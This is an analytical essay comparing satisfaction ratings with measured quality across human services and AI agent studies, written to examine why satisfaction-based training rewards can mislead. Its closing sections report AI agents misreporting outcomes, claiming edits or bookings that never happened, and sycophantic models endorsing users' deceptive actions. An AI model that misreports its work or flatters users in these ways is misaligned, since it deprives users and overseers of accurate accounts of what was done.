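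Displaying the title "Certified Financial Planner", Australia's leading credential, also made participants about five percentage points more likely to choose an adviser. In the pretest, people ranked an invented title, "Master Financial Planner", above every genuine credential except Certified Financial Planner.

Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, cautions in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice* that the experiment shows advisers could manipulate clients this way, not that they do. But misplaced trust is common. In a field study by the Australian securities regulator, which Agnew and colleagues cite, over 80% of consumers trusted the adviser they had met, although only 5% had received good advice by objective standards.

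The same result can occur in the migration without a scheming adviser. An owner checking the new database will probably look up customers they remember, who tend to be recent ones. If the missing 100 records are old entries in an outdated format, every lookup will succeed. Each success then raises the owner's opinion of the backup, even though the lookups provide little information about it.

### Citations, length and formatting

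Ordinary language model answers already contain many of these cues, and data from public voting sites can be used to estimate how much each one affects people's votes. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a site where people put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and voted for the better answer. Over seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

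They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from its wins and losses. To measure a feature such as length, the researchers added the difference between the two answers to the model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + βx)).

Here d is the difference in strength between the two models, x is the difference in the feature on a normalised scale, and β is the weight voters seem to give that feature. If two models are equally strong and β is zero, each wins half the time. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so an answer ahead by one unit would win about 55% of the votes against an equally strong model. For length, β was 0.334, which gives 58%. It fell to 0.156 for simple factual questions, where a long answer is less useful.

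People favored responses with more citations even when the cited pages were irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and citations to irrelevant pages had a coefficient of 0.27. Either figure turns an even contest into roughly 57 to 43. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect, so voters don't seem to have punished them.

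The researchers stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not insert irrelevant citations at random, and answers with many citations may have won votes for another reason, such as covering more ground. The votes were also not arbitrary. In a check of 100 of them, experts agreed with the user 68% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 50% by chance. Still, irrelevant citations did as well as relevant ones, which is hard to explain if most people opened the links.

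Formatting seems to matter less than length. In 2024, Tianle Li and colleagues did a similar analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, a general site of the same kind. When they included all the features in one model, the coefficient for length was about 0.25, while those for lists, headings and bold type were each about 0.02 or 0.03. Formatting looks more powerful in an analysis that leaves out length because formatted answers also tend to be long. In *Search Arena*, users asking for help with a text leaned towards a model without web search, though the preference was not statistically significant. The researchers noticed that this model often used lists and headings.

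Votes don't show whether people preferred an answer because it was long or because it was thorough. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by asking people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation expressed uncertainty. A twelve-page migration report that links to forty log files and expresses no uncertainty would therefore make the owner more confident in the work, even if the owner opened none of the files.

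### Agreement

Besides how a provider works or writes, people judge it by whether it agrees with them. The easy topics in the financial experiment influenced clients partly for this reason, because good advice on them confirmed what most clients already thought.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. A single conversation with an agreeable model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. Yet they rated the agreeable model as higher in quality and more trustworthy.

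Advice about a quarrel is a credence good whose value depends partly on how the other person sees the quarrel, and that person takes no part in the conversation. The participants knew only their own side of the story when they rated the advice, and they gave high ratings to advice that flattered that side.

An agent doing delegated work has many chances to agree with the owner. Suppose the owner tells it to skip any customer who hasn't bought anything for three years. An agent that calls this a sensible clean-up and proceeds will seem easier to work with than one that replies that the firm may need those records for a tax audit. The effect could be smaller in technical work than in personal advice, because many people would accept correction about databases more gracefully than correction about how they treated a friend. Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, so their experiments don't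 show whether it is smaller.

### When presentation deserves credit

Presentation is part of what the customer pays for, which is a serious objection to treating all this as error. Grönroos (2001), in *The perceived service quality concept*, argues that services are processes rather than things, and that customers consume the process as well as its outcome. A clear report helps the firm's owner find the restore instructions in an emergency, explain the change to staff and notice a decision they disagree with. An informed judge with full access to the work would give credit for that too, and a reward that left it out would train agents to build good databases that nobody understands.

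But the owner may count the report twice, once for its own usefulness and again as evidence about the records and the backup. Suppose an extra point of clarity in the report adds one point of real value and also leads the owner to rate the hidden work half a point higher. Satisfaction then rises by 1.5 points, while an extra point of quality in the backup doesn't raise it at all. An agent rewarded on satisfaction therefore has reason to spend its time on the report even when that time would be better spent on the backup.

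Some of the experiments can distinguish the two kinds of credit. A link to an irrelevant page is useless as a citation, so if it wins votes, it does so by making the answer look better supported than it is. In Buell and Norton's fourth experiment, the researchers told everyone how many sites the service would search, yet people who watched the display gave a higher estimate afterwards, averaging 11.9 compared with 8.7. The display had changed their beliefs about the work as well as their enjoyment of the wait. Sound advice about credit cards is useful, but its usefulness can't explain why clients thought equally well of an adviser who was wrong about both investment topics.

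Treating presentation as evidence of quality can be reasonable, since careless workers often write careless reports. In an invented example, 60% of migrations are complete, and human contractors write a tidy report after 90% of complete migrations and 50% of incomplete ones. An owner who receives a tidy report should then raise their estimate that the migration is complete from 60% to 73%. If an agent writes an equally tidy report every time, the report no longer helps distinguish complete migrations from incomplete ones, and the estimate should stay at 60%. Owners who learned from human contractors will still believe 73%. The concern applies beyond this example because a language model can write fluently about work it did badly, so neatness may be weaker evidence from an agent than from a person.

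Visibility can also improve the work itself. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* reports two field and two laboratory experiments in food service, in which customers and staff could see each other. This contributed to a 22.2% rise in customer-reported quality and cut service time by 19.2%. Part of the cause was that employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated, and it's far from clear that seeing the customer would have the same effect on software.

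A visible process can offer something to check in both cases. If the report gave the number of records in each database, 5,000 in the old and 4,900 in the new, the owner could see that 100 records were missing without knowing anything about databases, but would also rate the agent a star or two lower.

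## Satisfaction and measured quality in medicine, teaching, law and product reviews

If satisfaction becomes less informative as quality becomes harder to check, we should see this in human services, where researchers have had decades to measure both. Doctors can audit other doctors' records, students sit exams after rating their teachers, and laboratories test the products that shoppers review. Medicine has by far the most data.

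### Patients' ratings and medical records

*Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) is the most direct test of whether patients' satisfaction matches the measured quality of their care. It covered 236 vulnerable patients aged 65 or over in two American managed care organisations. The researchers used medical records and interviews to score each patient's care over 13 months against 207 quality indicators for 22 conditions, then compared the scores with the patients' own overall ratings. The average rating was about 8 out of 10, although patients received the recommended care only 55% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The patient satisfaction trap*.

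Patients who thought their doctors communicated well gave higher ratings, but technical quality had no significant association with the ratings. John Chang concluded in a press release from RAND (2006), the research institute that co-led the study, that "we need to look at medical records" to judge technical quality. The study's main weakness is its sample size. A sample of 236 people gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of about 0.18, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link.

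*Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* (2015) reports how client and staff ratings of the same primary care clinics in Ghana correlated with technical quality. The correlation was −0.10 for clients and 0.46 for staff. Staff see more of a clinic's work and know what good practice looks like, which could explain the difference. But they may also share the inspectors' ideas about what counts as quality, which would raise their correlation regardless of what they could see.

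The wording of the question may matter too. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* (2019) compared patients' answers with an audit of the organisations that treated them. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.21 with the overall audit score, which was not statistically significant. Patients' ratings of their own mental health outcome correlated slightly more strongly with the score, at 0.33. Among the parts of the audit, satisfaction correlated significantly with whether patients had a care plan (0.27), which a patient would know, but not with the quality of drug treatment (0.11). The differences between these figures are small, and with so many correlations in one table, a few will look meaningful by chance.

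### Satisfaction and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a much larger study, linked higher patient satisfaction to a higher risk of death. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, with death records for 36,428 of them. It measured satisfaction with five questions, four of which were about whether doctors listened, explained, showed respect and spent enough time. Over an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for age, income, illness and many other factors. In the year after the survey, the most satisfied quarter also spent 8.8% more on health care and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission.

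Fenton and colleagues suggested that patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, and that doctors often agree, which pleases the patients but exposes them to side effects. If that were the cause of the study's results, doctors would have earned higher satisfaction scores for care that harmed their patients.

However, the study did not measure the quality of care, and *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) listed methodological reasons why its result might be spurious. The most obvious is that very sick people get more attention from their doctors, so they may report better communication and also die sooner. The original paper had already addressed this objection. The most satisfied patients rated their own health higher than other patients rated theirs, and when the researchers excluded people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases,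 the extra risk of death rose to 44%.

Xu, Buta and colleagues reanalysed the same survey and divided the deaths into those that medical care could have prevented and those it could not. Satisfaction was associated only with deaths that care could not have prevented. This is evidence against the idea that satisfied patients were dying of worse care, though splitting the deaths leaves fewer in each group and makes a real effect easier to miss. They also found that more than half of respondents moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single survey is a poor measure of how satisfied someone was over the next four years.

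Several members of the original team studied the question again with a larger sample. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, followed 92,952 adults for two years, during which 907 died. Satisfaction was not associated with death when they adjusted only for social and demographic factors. After they also adjusted for people's ratings of their own health, the odds of death were 57% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied. Further adjusting for chronic diseases and use of health care changed the result little. The association appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

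Jerant and colleagues argue that illness can't explain the link, because adjusting for health should shrink a link caused by illness, and here the link appeared only after the adjustment. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the health measures that made the difference were the patients' own ratings. Suppose two women both call their health "good", but one of them rates most things generously. She is probably the sicker of the two, and she will probably also give her doctor a higher score. Comparing people with equal self-rated health would then link satisfaction to death even if every doctor were equally competent. Fenton and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be easier to satisfy. The mortality studies therefore don't establish that pleasing patients harms them.

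*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings Among Patient Panels* (Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) provided a better test of the proposed mechanism by examining the patients of 100,743 primary care professionals. The study counted how often patients received eight services that rarely help the people who receive them, such as scans for ordinary back pain and prostate tests for men over 75. To avoid confusing doctors' habits with patients' temperaments, it took the counts from one sample of patients and the ratings from another that barely overlapped with it. It sorted the practices into ten groups, from least to most wasteful.

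Doctors whose patients got a great deal of pointless care received practically the same ratings as doctors whose patients got very little. Patients in the most wasteful group reported longer waits, but apart from waiting times, the largest difference between any two groups was 0.058 points on a ten-point scale. This counts against the theory that doctors get good ratings by overtreating, but it also suggests that ratings are a poor guide to quality.

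Jerant and colleagues mention that some of the same researchers have also found that patients are less satisfied when a clinician refuses a request. The two findings are compatible, because a patient notices a refusal at once but has no particular reason to think that a scan the doctor advised was unnecessary.

### Online ratings of doctors

Timothy Daskivich and colleagues (2018) compared ratings on five consumer websites with professional assessments of 78 specialists in eight fields. The assessments included specialty-specific performance scores and reviews by primary care physicians and administrators. None of these assessments correlated strongly with consumer ratings. Among the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance, only 5% to 32% were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the website (Becker's Hospital Review, *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care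 quality, study shows*). If ratings were unrelated to performance, the figure would be about 25%.

The websites did agree with one another, and the researchers, quoted by Healthcare Dive, inferred that they all measure something "unrelated to performance". Averaging the sites' ratings would therefore give a more stable score but not a better one, as expected of a biased signal. However, the sample is small, and the professional benchmarks are also flawed. *Data Quality Issues With Physician-Rating Websites* (2020), a systematic review, points out that standard clinical measures emphasise the process of care and do not isolate the quality of an individual doctor.

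*The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 223,715 reviews of 41,104 physicians in ten American cities. Its measure of quality was a list of "Top Doctors" chosen by other physicians, which included 1,142 of the sample. Overall, the listed doctors had no better ratings than the rest. They did have better ratings in family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and allergy care, where patients talk to the doctor in an office, often repeatedly. In anaesthesiology, where the patient is unconscious during the procedure, ratings did not match peer opinion.

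This pattern fits the thesis, but it may be weaker evidence than it appears, because physicians also choose "Top Doctors" partly by reputation, and a pleasant manner could help a family doctor with colleagues as well as patients.

### Hospitals with more satisfied patients

The case for patient ratings is strongest when researchers compare whole institutions. In a 2013 systematic review, Cathal Doyle and colleagues covered 55 studies of patient experience, safety and clinical effectiveness. They found 429 positive associations, 127 cases of no association, and few negative associations. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues also concluded in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (2014) that better patient experiences are associated with better outcomes and safer hospitals.

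This kind of count gives tiny and large associations equal weight. It also includes studies in which patients reported on both their care and their own health, so cheerful patients can produce a positive association by rating both highly, whatever the quality of their care. The 2013 review itself described the evidence as mixed for technical quality measured by other means.

*Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) looked again at safety and found less consistent results. Of 30 studies, seven found a consistent positive association between patient experience and safety, six found none, and 17 had mixed results. None found that worse experience went with better safety. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They work for a charity that sells patient surveys, which if anything makes their caution more credible.

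All six null studies used only an overall measure of satisfaction, so King and colleagues suggested that specific questions, such as those about communication, might detect safety problems better. That may be right, but five of the seven consistently positive studies also used only an overall measure. And a study that asks about ten aspects of care has ten chances to find at least one association, so it is likely to fall in the "mixed" group whichever type of question works best.

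The strongest evidence in favour of ratings comes from *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, by Doyle, Graves and Gruber, which studies patients brought in by ambulance. A simple comparison of hospitals is unfair if the sickest patients go to the best ones. The paper avoids this problem because American ambulance companies tend to take patients to particular hospitals, while chance largely decides which company answers a call. In New York, for instance, among patients who lived in the same postal code as a public hospital, fire department ambulances took 64% to that hospital and private non-profit ambulances took 29%. Similar people with similar emergencies therefore end up in different hospitals almost at random.

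Patients sent by chance to hospitals with lower satisfaction scores were more likely to be readmitted and more likely to die. Across all the study's measures of hospital quality, which also included death rates and adherence to good practice, high-scoring hospitals produced outcomes 10% to 15% better than low-scoring ones. The study covers only emergencies among older patients, and it doesn't show that a hospital would save lives by pleasing patients more.

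Less rigorous studies support the same conclusion. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (2022) reports that Boulding and colleagues linked satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (2019) describes a study by Thomas Tsai and colleagues, which found that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at highly rated hospitals, mostly because patients needed less care afterwards.

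Ratings can work for hospitals even though they failed for the 236 patients in Chang's study. One reason is that a hospital's score averages many people's views, so generous and harsh raters roughly cancel out. Patients also know how long the nurse took to come, whether the ward was clean and whether anyone explained their pills before they went home. A hospital with enough good nurses will do well on all of this, and its nurses will also be more likely to catch an infection early, so patients' ratings indirectly reflect care they didn't see.

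Satisfaction ratings work for comparing institutions, but they may not distinguish the patients a given hospital treated well from those it treated badly. A training reward has to do something much closer to distinguishing those patients. Average satisfaction might correctly rank two agents but be nearly useless for deciding which of one agent's migrations to reinforce.

### Students' ratings and what they learned

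Teaching has produced cleaner experiments than medicine, because a university can assign students to classes at random and give everyone the same exam. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues did this with 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard. One group attended a polished lecture while the other studied the same material by solving problems in small groups with the instructor's help. The groups swapped for the next topic. After each class, the students said how much they felt they had learned and then took a multiple-choice test.

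The students who had solved problems scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than those who had heard a lecture, but rated their own learning about 0.56 standard deviations lower. A training signal based on those ratings would have favoured the lecture. The researchers thought students had mistaken the effort of working things out for a sign that they weren't learning, while a fluent lecture made the subject seem easy. The experiment covered only two class sessions at one very selective university, and the students were used to lectures. The misjudgement can change, since students became more favourable to active learning when an instructor explained its benefits early in the course.

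Scott Carrell and James West's *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) used data on more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy to measure how much each professor raised results in the current course and in follow-on courses. This was possible because the academy assigns students to professors at random, sets common exams and requires everyone to take the follow-on courses. Student evaluations correlated positively with a professor's effect on current results and negatively with the effect on later results. Students of less experienced professors tended to do better on the current exam, while students of more experienced professors tended to do better in later courses.

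Some professors may teach closely to the exam, which students appreciate at the time, while others teach the subject more deeply and get lower ratings. The effects were modest and a military academy is an unusual setting, but Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari (2014) also found a negative relationship between teaching evaluations and students' later performance at Bocconi University in Milan.

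Older research was more encouraging. A well-known 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and achievement, based on courses in which several instructors taught parallel sections with a common exam. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez re-examined this literature in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017). The high correlations came mainly from small studies, which are more likely to be published when their results are striking. Large studies found little or no correlation, and the updated analysis found no significant correlation. Most of these studies measured achievement with the final exam in the same course, so even this result concerns learning that was about to be graded.

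### Clients' views of their lawyers

Legal work is more like a delegated task than a lecture is. A client hands over a problem, sees letters and an outcome, and usually can't tell whether a better lawyer would have got more. Richard Moorhead, Avrom Sherr and Alan Paterson (2003) studied this in *What Clients Know*, using a large pilot of publicly funded legal advice in England and Wales in which experienced practitioners reviewed case files. They concluded that clients could report usefully on how an adviser listened, explained and kept in touch, but their satisfaction was a poor guide to technical competence.

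The measure of quality here is another lawyer's opinion of the file, and a lawyer can keep an excellent file while giving poor advice in person. The clients were also people with civil problems who qualified for public funding. A company's legal department would probably judge quality better, because it buys the same service every month and employs its own lawyers.

### Star ratings and laboratory tests

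Products should be easier to judge, since someone who has owned a vacuum cleaner for six months has had plenty of time to evaluate it. In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared average Amazon user ratings with laboratory scores from Consumer Reports, a non-profit testing organisation, for 1,272 products in 120 categories. The average correlation was only 0.18. Of two products in the same category, the one with more stars had the better test score 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Ratings also tended to be higher for expensive products and premium brands when test scores were equal.

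The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three replies. Russell Winer and Peter Fader argued that low correlations were unsurprising and did not necessarily matter, since users and laboratories evaluate different things. Itamar Simonson questioned whether Consumer Reports deserved to be the standard, and Robert Kozinets pointed to the information in written reviews that a star average omits. These are fair objections to treating the 0.18 correlation as a measure of error. A tester may give weight to energy use while a buyer cares about noise, and the buyer is the authority on noise. But De Langhe and colleagues' original data partly answer these objections. Consumer Reports scores predicted resale prices and user ratings did not, which suggests that the laboratory was measuring something buyers eventually pay for.

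This case complicates a simple version of the thesis, because owners can check a good deal about a vacuum cleaner, yet their ratings still matched measured quality poorly. Some tested features are hidden from owners, such as how a child seat behaves in a crash, but the larger difficulty may be that owners have nothing to compare the product with. Laboratory testers run twenty vacuum cleaners over the same carpet, while an owner has one and knows that it picks up dirt. Checking quality requires a standard of comparison as well as access to the product. The owner of a migrated database also lacks that standard, having seen only one migration.

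### What experts do when customers can't check

Ratings studies take the quality of the work as given. A group of undercover experiments tested how providers behave when they believe a customer can't judge that quality. None of them measured satisfaction, but they come closer than the ratings studies to varying only the customer's ability to check the work.

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues sent assistants on 348 taxi rides in Athens. The assistants posed as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who didn't seem to know the city. Passengers who also seemed not to know the local fares were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Drivers thus cheated passengers on the things they didn't know, so a Greek visitor who knew the fares but not the route paid the correct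 rate for an unnecessarily long trip.

Computer repair is closer to the work people now give to agents. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) took computers with the same known fault to repair shops in Austria. When the customer mentioned that insurance would pay, the average bill rose by more than 80%. Insurance reduced the customer's reason to look closely at the invoice without changing what the customer knew about computers. People can therefore fail to check work that they are able to check, if they have little to gain from doing so.

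In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in and around Zurich, and 28% recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with short waiting times, who presumably had free appointments, were more likely to do so. Some of the dentists who recommended treatment may have sincerely disagreed with the experts who had examined the patient beforehand, and the study's results don't separate honest mistakes from attempts to sell treatment. An ordinary patient couldn't have told the difference either, and would have had no reason to give a lower rating for a careful but unnecessary filling.

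Not all of this applies to AI, because taxi drivers cheat to earn more from the ride, and an AI agent doesn't earn money from its work. Still, 72% of the dentists turned down easy money, probably because of professional norms or conscience. Satisfaction scores in human services benefit from these restraints but didn't create them.

### How much checkability explains

The table sorts the main results by how well the rater could see the kind of quality the researchers measured. The middle column is a judgement, since none of these studies measured how well raters could check that quality.

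| Ratings compared with measured quality | Could the rater see it? | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic staff and technical quality, Ghana | Mostly | 0.46 |
| Hospital averages, readmission and death (Doyle, Graves and Gruber) | Partly | Positive |
| Shoppers and laboratory tests | Partly, with nothing to compare | 0.18 |
| Older patients and audited care (Chang and colleagues) | Hardly | None detected |
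| Patients and wasteful care (Sanghavi and colleagues) | Hardly | Close to zero |
| Clinic clients and technical quality, Ghana | Hardly | −0.10 |
| Students and results in later courses | Not yet | Negative |

How easily raters can check quality roughly explains the order of the rows, but not the results at either end of the table. Hospital patients can't assess most of what keeps them alive, yet their ratings predict survival. At the other end, raters' inability to see quality should bring the correlation between ratings and quality to zero, so something else must make it negative.

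The toy model introduced earlier shows what that could be, once its visible part V and hidden part H no longer have to vary independently. The covariance between satisfaction and quality, which has the same sign as their correlation, is then

cov(S, Q) = var(V) + cov(V, H).

The second term is positive when providers who do the visible part well also tend to do the hidden part well. It is negative when they achieve visible quality at the expense of hidden quality, and if it is negative enough, the whole sum is negative.

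In an invented example, hidden quality has four times the variance of visible quality, and the ratings have no random error. If V and H are independent, satisfaction has a correlation of 0.45 with quality, as before. This rises to 0.81 if V and H have a correlation of 0.6 and falls to −0.12 if their correlation is −0.6, even though the user sees the same things in all three cases.

Hospitals look like the second case, because good staffing improves both what patients notice and what they don't. The professors at the Air Force Academy look like the third, if preparing students for this term's exam took time away from teaching the ideas they would need next year. Most of the medical studies fall between the two, with weak links between satisfaction and quality that a modest amount of general competence could explain. The same rating form can therefore be informative in one field and misleading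 in another, depending on whether people can make their work look better than it is and whether they benefit from doing so.

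## Satisfaction and measured success when the delegate is an AI agent

AI agents are easier to study than doctors or lawyers because researchers can randomly assign people a stronger or weaker agent, record every action it takes, and often check the result with a program. Several studies have used these advantages to compare people's opinions of an agent's work with how well the agent did, though the studies differ a good deal in who gave the opinions and how much of the work those people saw.

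### Worse deals that seemed just as fair

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to ordinary delegation, because real people handed over a real job. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another on the office messaging system, without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees afterwards brought in the goods and exchanged them.

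The researchers ran four versions of this market in parallel without telling participants how they differed. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The real exchanges followed one of the all-Opus versions, but participants didn't learn which one until they had answered a survey about all four.

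Opus did better for its clients. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. The average price across all deals was about $20. One buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

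Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, so 4 meant fair to both. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. These averages could match even if Haiku's deals were less fair. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, buyers and sellers who lost out with Haiku would have pulled the average in opposite directions and left it near 4. A deal can also be fair without being well negotiated. A price of $38 for a broken bicycle may be fair to both sides even though a better negotiator would have got $65.

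Two other survey questions came closer to measuring satisfaction. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. On a seven-point satisfaction scale, people rated Opus's deals 0.217 points higher than Haiku's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

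The study was too small to establish that. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for a standard test to rule out chance. Even if 70% of people truly preferred Opus's results, a study of this size would detect it only about half the time. The margin of error on the satisfaction scores was about half a point, so Opus's true advantage could have been as large as 0.7 points. A safer conclusion is that satisfaction was a much less sensitive measure than deals and prices, which did differ between the models.

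The survey also let participants compare all four sets of results, which most customers can't do. But the sets differed in the items traded as well as the prices, and someone could sensibly prefer the market where they got a book they wanted over the one where they earned an extra $10. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and a few dollars per item probably mattered little to them. At least one had asked for an agent that colleagues would see as nice rather than as a haggler. These factors would weaken the link between prices and satisfaction even if everyone judged their own results correctly.

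### Pleasant conversations about failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study, had a clearer measure of success. It used a test called τ²-bench to examine customer service agents for a fictional shop and a fictional airline. A language model plays the customer, and a largely automatic check then establishes whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. Three people independently rated 150 of these conversations on a seven-point scale without knowing which had succeeded.

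The panel gave 40 conversations a satisfaction score of at least 5, and 23 of those 40 (57.5%) had failed. To judge how well the scores tracked success, we should compare this figure with the base rate, the share of all the conversations that failed.

| Panel's satisfaction score | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

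Conversations with good satisfaction scores failed 57.5% of the time, as often as the rest, so a good score carried no information about whether the agent had done its job. That figure depends on how often the agent failed overall, so it doesn't estimate how often satisfied customers are let down in general. If only 10% of all the conversations had failed, equally uninformative scores would have produced a 10% failure rate among the satisfying ones. Across all 150 conversations, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147, close enough to zero for chance to explain the minus sign. Because only 40 conversations scored well, the true failure rate among such conversations could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%, and the ratings may have carried a little information that the study missed.

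One of the failures closely resembles the database migration. A customer asked the agent to change all of their pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck in size small. The agent replied that it had completed both modifications, but it had left one pending order unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

The raters could hardly have known whether the agent had succeeded, because they saw only the messages that the customer would see, not what the agent did in the database. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. They also weren't the customers, so they never experienced the results of a mistake, such as receiving the wrong T-shirt. The study therefore measured how closely satisfaction with the conversation alone tracked success, and there was almost no relationship. The panel's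 ratings of helpfulness, clarity and respect had no clear connection with success either.

The sample was also unusual because all the conversations came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under 12 settings, four of which the researchers had chosen to cripple it. Three of the crippled versions could write only very short replies, and they received the three lowest average scores, between 2.69 and 3.12. The fourth could write normally but had to stop after six steps, before it could change anything. It failed every task and still averaged 4.64, higher than all but one of the other 11 versions. With only about a dozen rated conversations per version, the exact averages mean little, but the raters apparently didn't notice when work was missing, though they did notice broken sentences.

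Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models score about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents, which had failed in 40.2% of them. One scorer played an ordinary shopper and saw only the visible chat. Another saw the task and the agent's actions, and was told to give the most weight to whether the agent followed company policy and resolved the task. The simulated shopper scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The task-focused scorer did so 73% of the time, and the human panel, on its smaller sample, 44%. Of the conversations that the task-focused scorer approved, 20.0% had failed, half the overall rate.

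The researchers attribute this to the evidence each scorer had. That is plausible, but the scorers also answered different questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing more evidence from the effect of being asked about the task. The advantage was also much smaller on the 150 conversations that the human panel rated, where 47.6% of those the task-focused scorer approved had failed, compared with a base failure rate of 57.3%.

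Satisfaction ratings were better at comparing agents when averaged than at judging single conversations. Hospital ratings also work better as averages. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the worse agent got the higher average rating from the imitation shopper in only about 10% of pairs. When the gap was smaller, this happened in about 30% of pairs. On single conversations, the imitation shopper's ratings did no better than chance, and training rewards are used to make distinctions closer to these.

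### Ratings before and after users see what happened

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied what the judge could see while keeping the judge and the work the same, which neither of these studies did. They tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks such as ordering food, booking a stay or gathering information for a decision. A language model played 44 people. It worded each request as the person it was playing might, answered the agent's questions, and rated the result from 1 to 5. Separate checks measured how much of the original task the agent had completed.

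Some tasks required the agent to change something on a copy of a real website, for example by sending an email. After reading the agent's final reply, simulated users believed that 56% of 800 failed attempts at these tasks had succeeded. That figure fell to 27% when the researchers then showed them what had changed on the site. The chance that users rated a success above a failure rose from 62% to 76%, although the second figure covers fewer tasks.

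Part of the problem was that agents misreported their own results. Li and colleagues looked at attempts that scored lower than the same model's attempt at the original wording of the task. In 45% of these attempts at information tasks, and 26% of those at tasks that change a site, the agent's final reply didn't match what had happened. The better models misreported less often. On tasks that change a site, the rate ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

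Failed attempts got higher ratings when the agent misreported the outcome. They averaged 3.47, compared with 3.13 when the agent was accurate, excluding cases where the user had asked it to stop early. Users believed that 55% of the misreported tasks were done, compared with 41% of the accurately reported ones. The researchers didn't assign true and false replies at random, so the tasks in the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the simulated booking assistant learned to announce bookings it hadn't made from the same pattern of ratings.

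Completing the task didn't guarantee satisfaction either. Of 646 attempts that met every requirement of the original task, 62.7% got the top rating and 25.9% got a 3 or lower. When the agent received the original instruction instead of a simulated person's rewording of it, 84.1% of complete successes got the top rating. People add their own wishes when they make a request, and an agent can meet every official requirement and still ignore those wishes.

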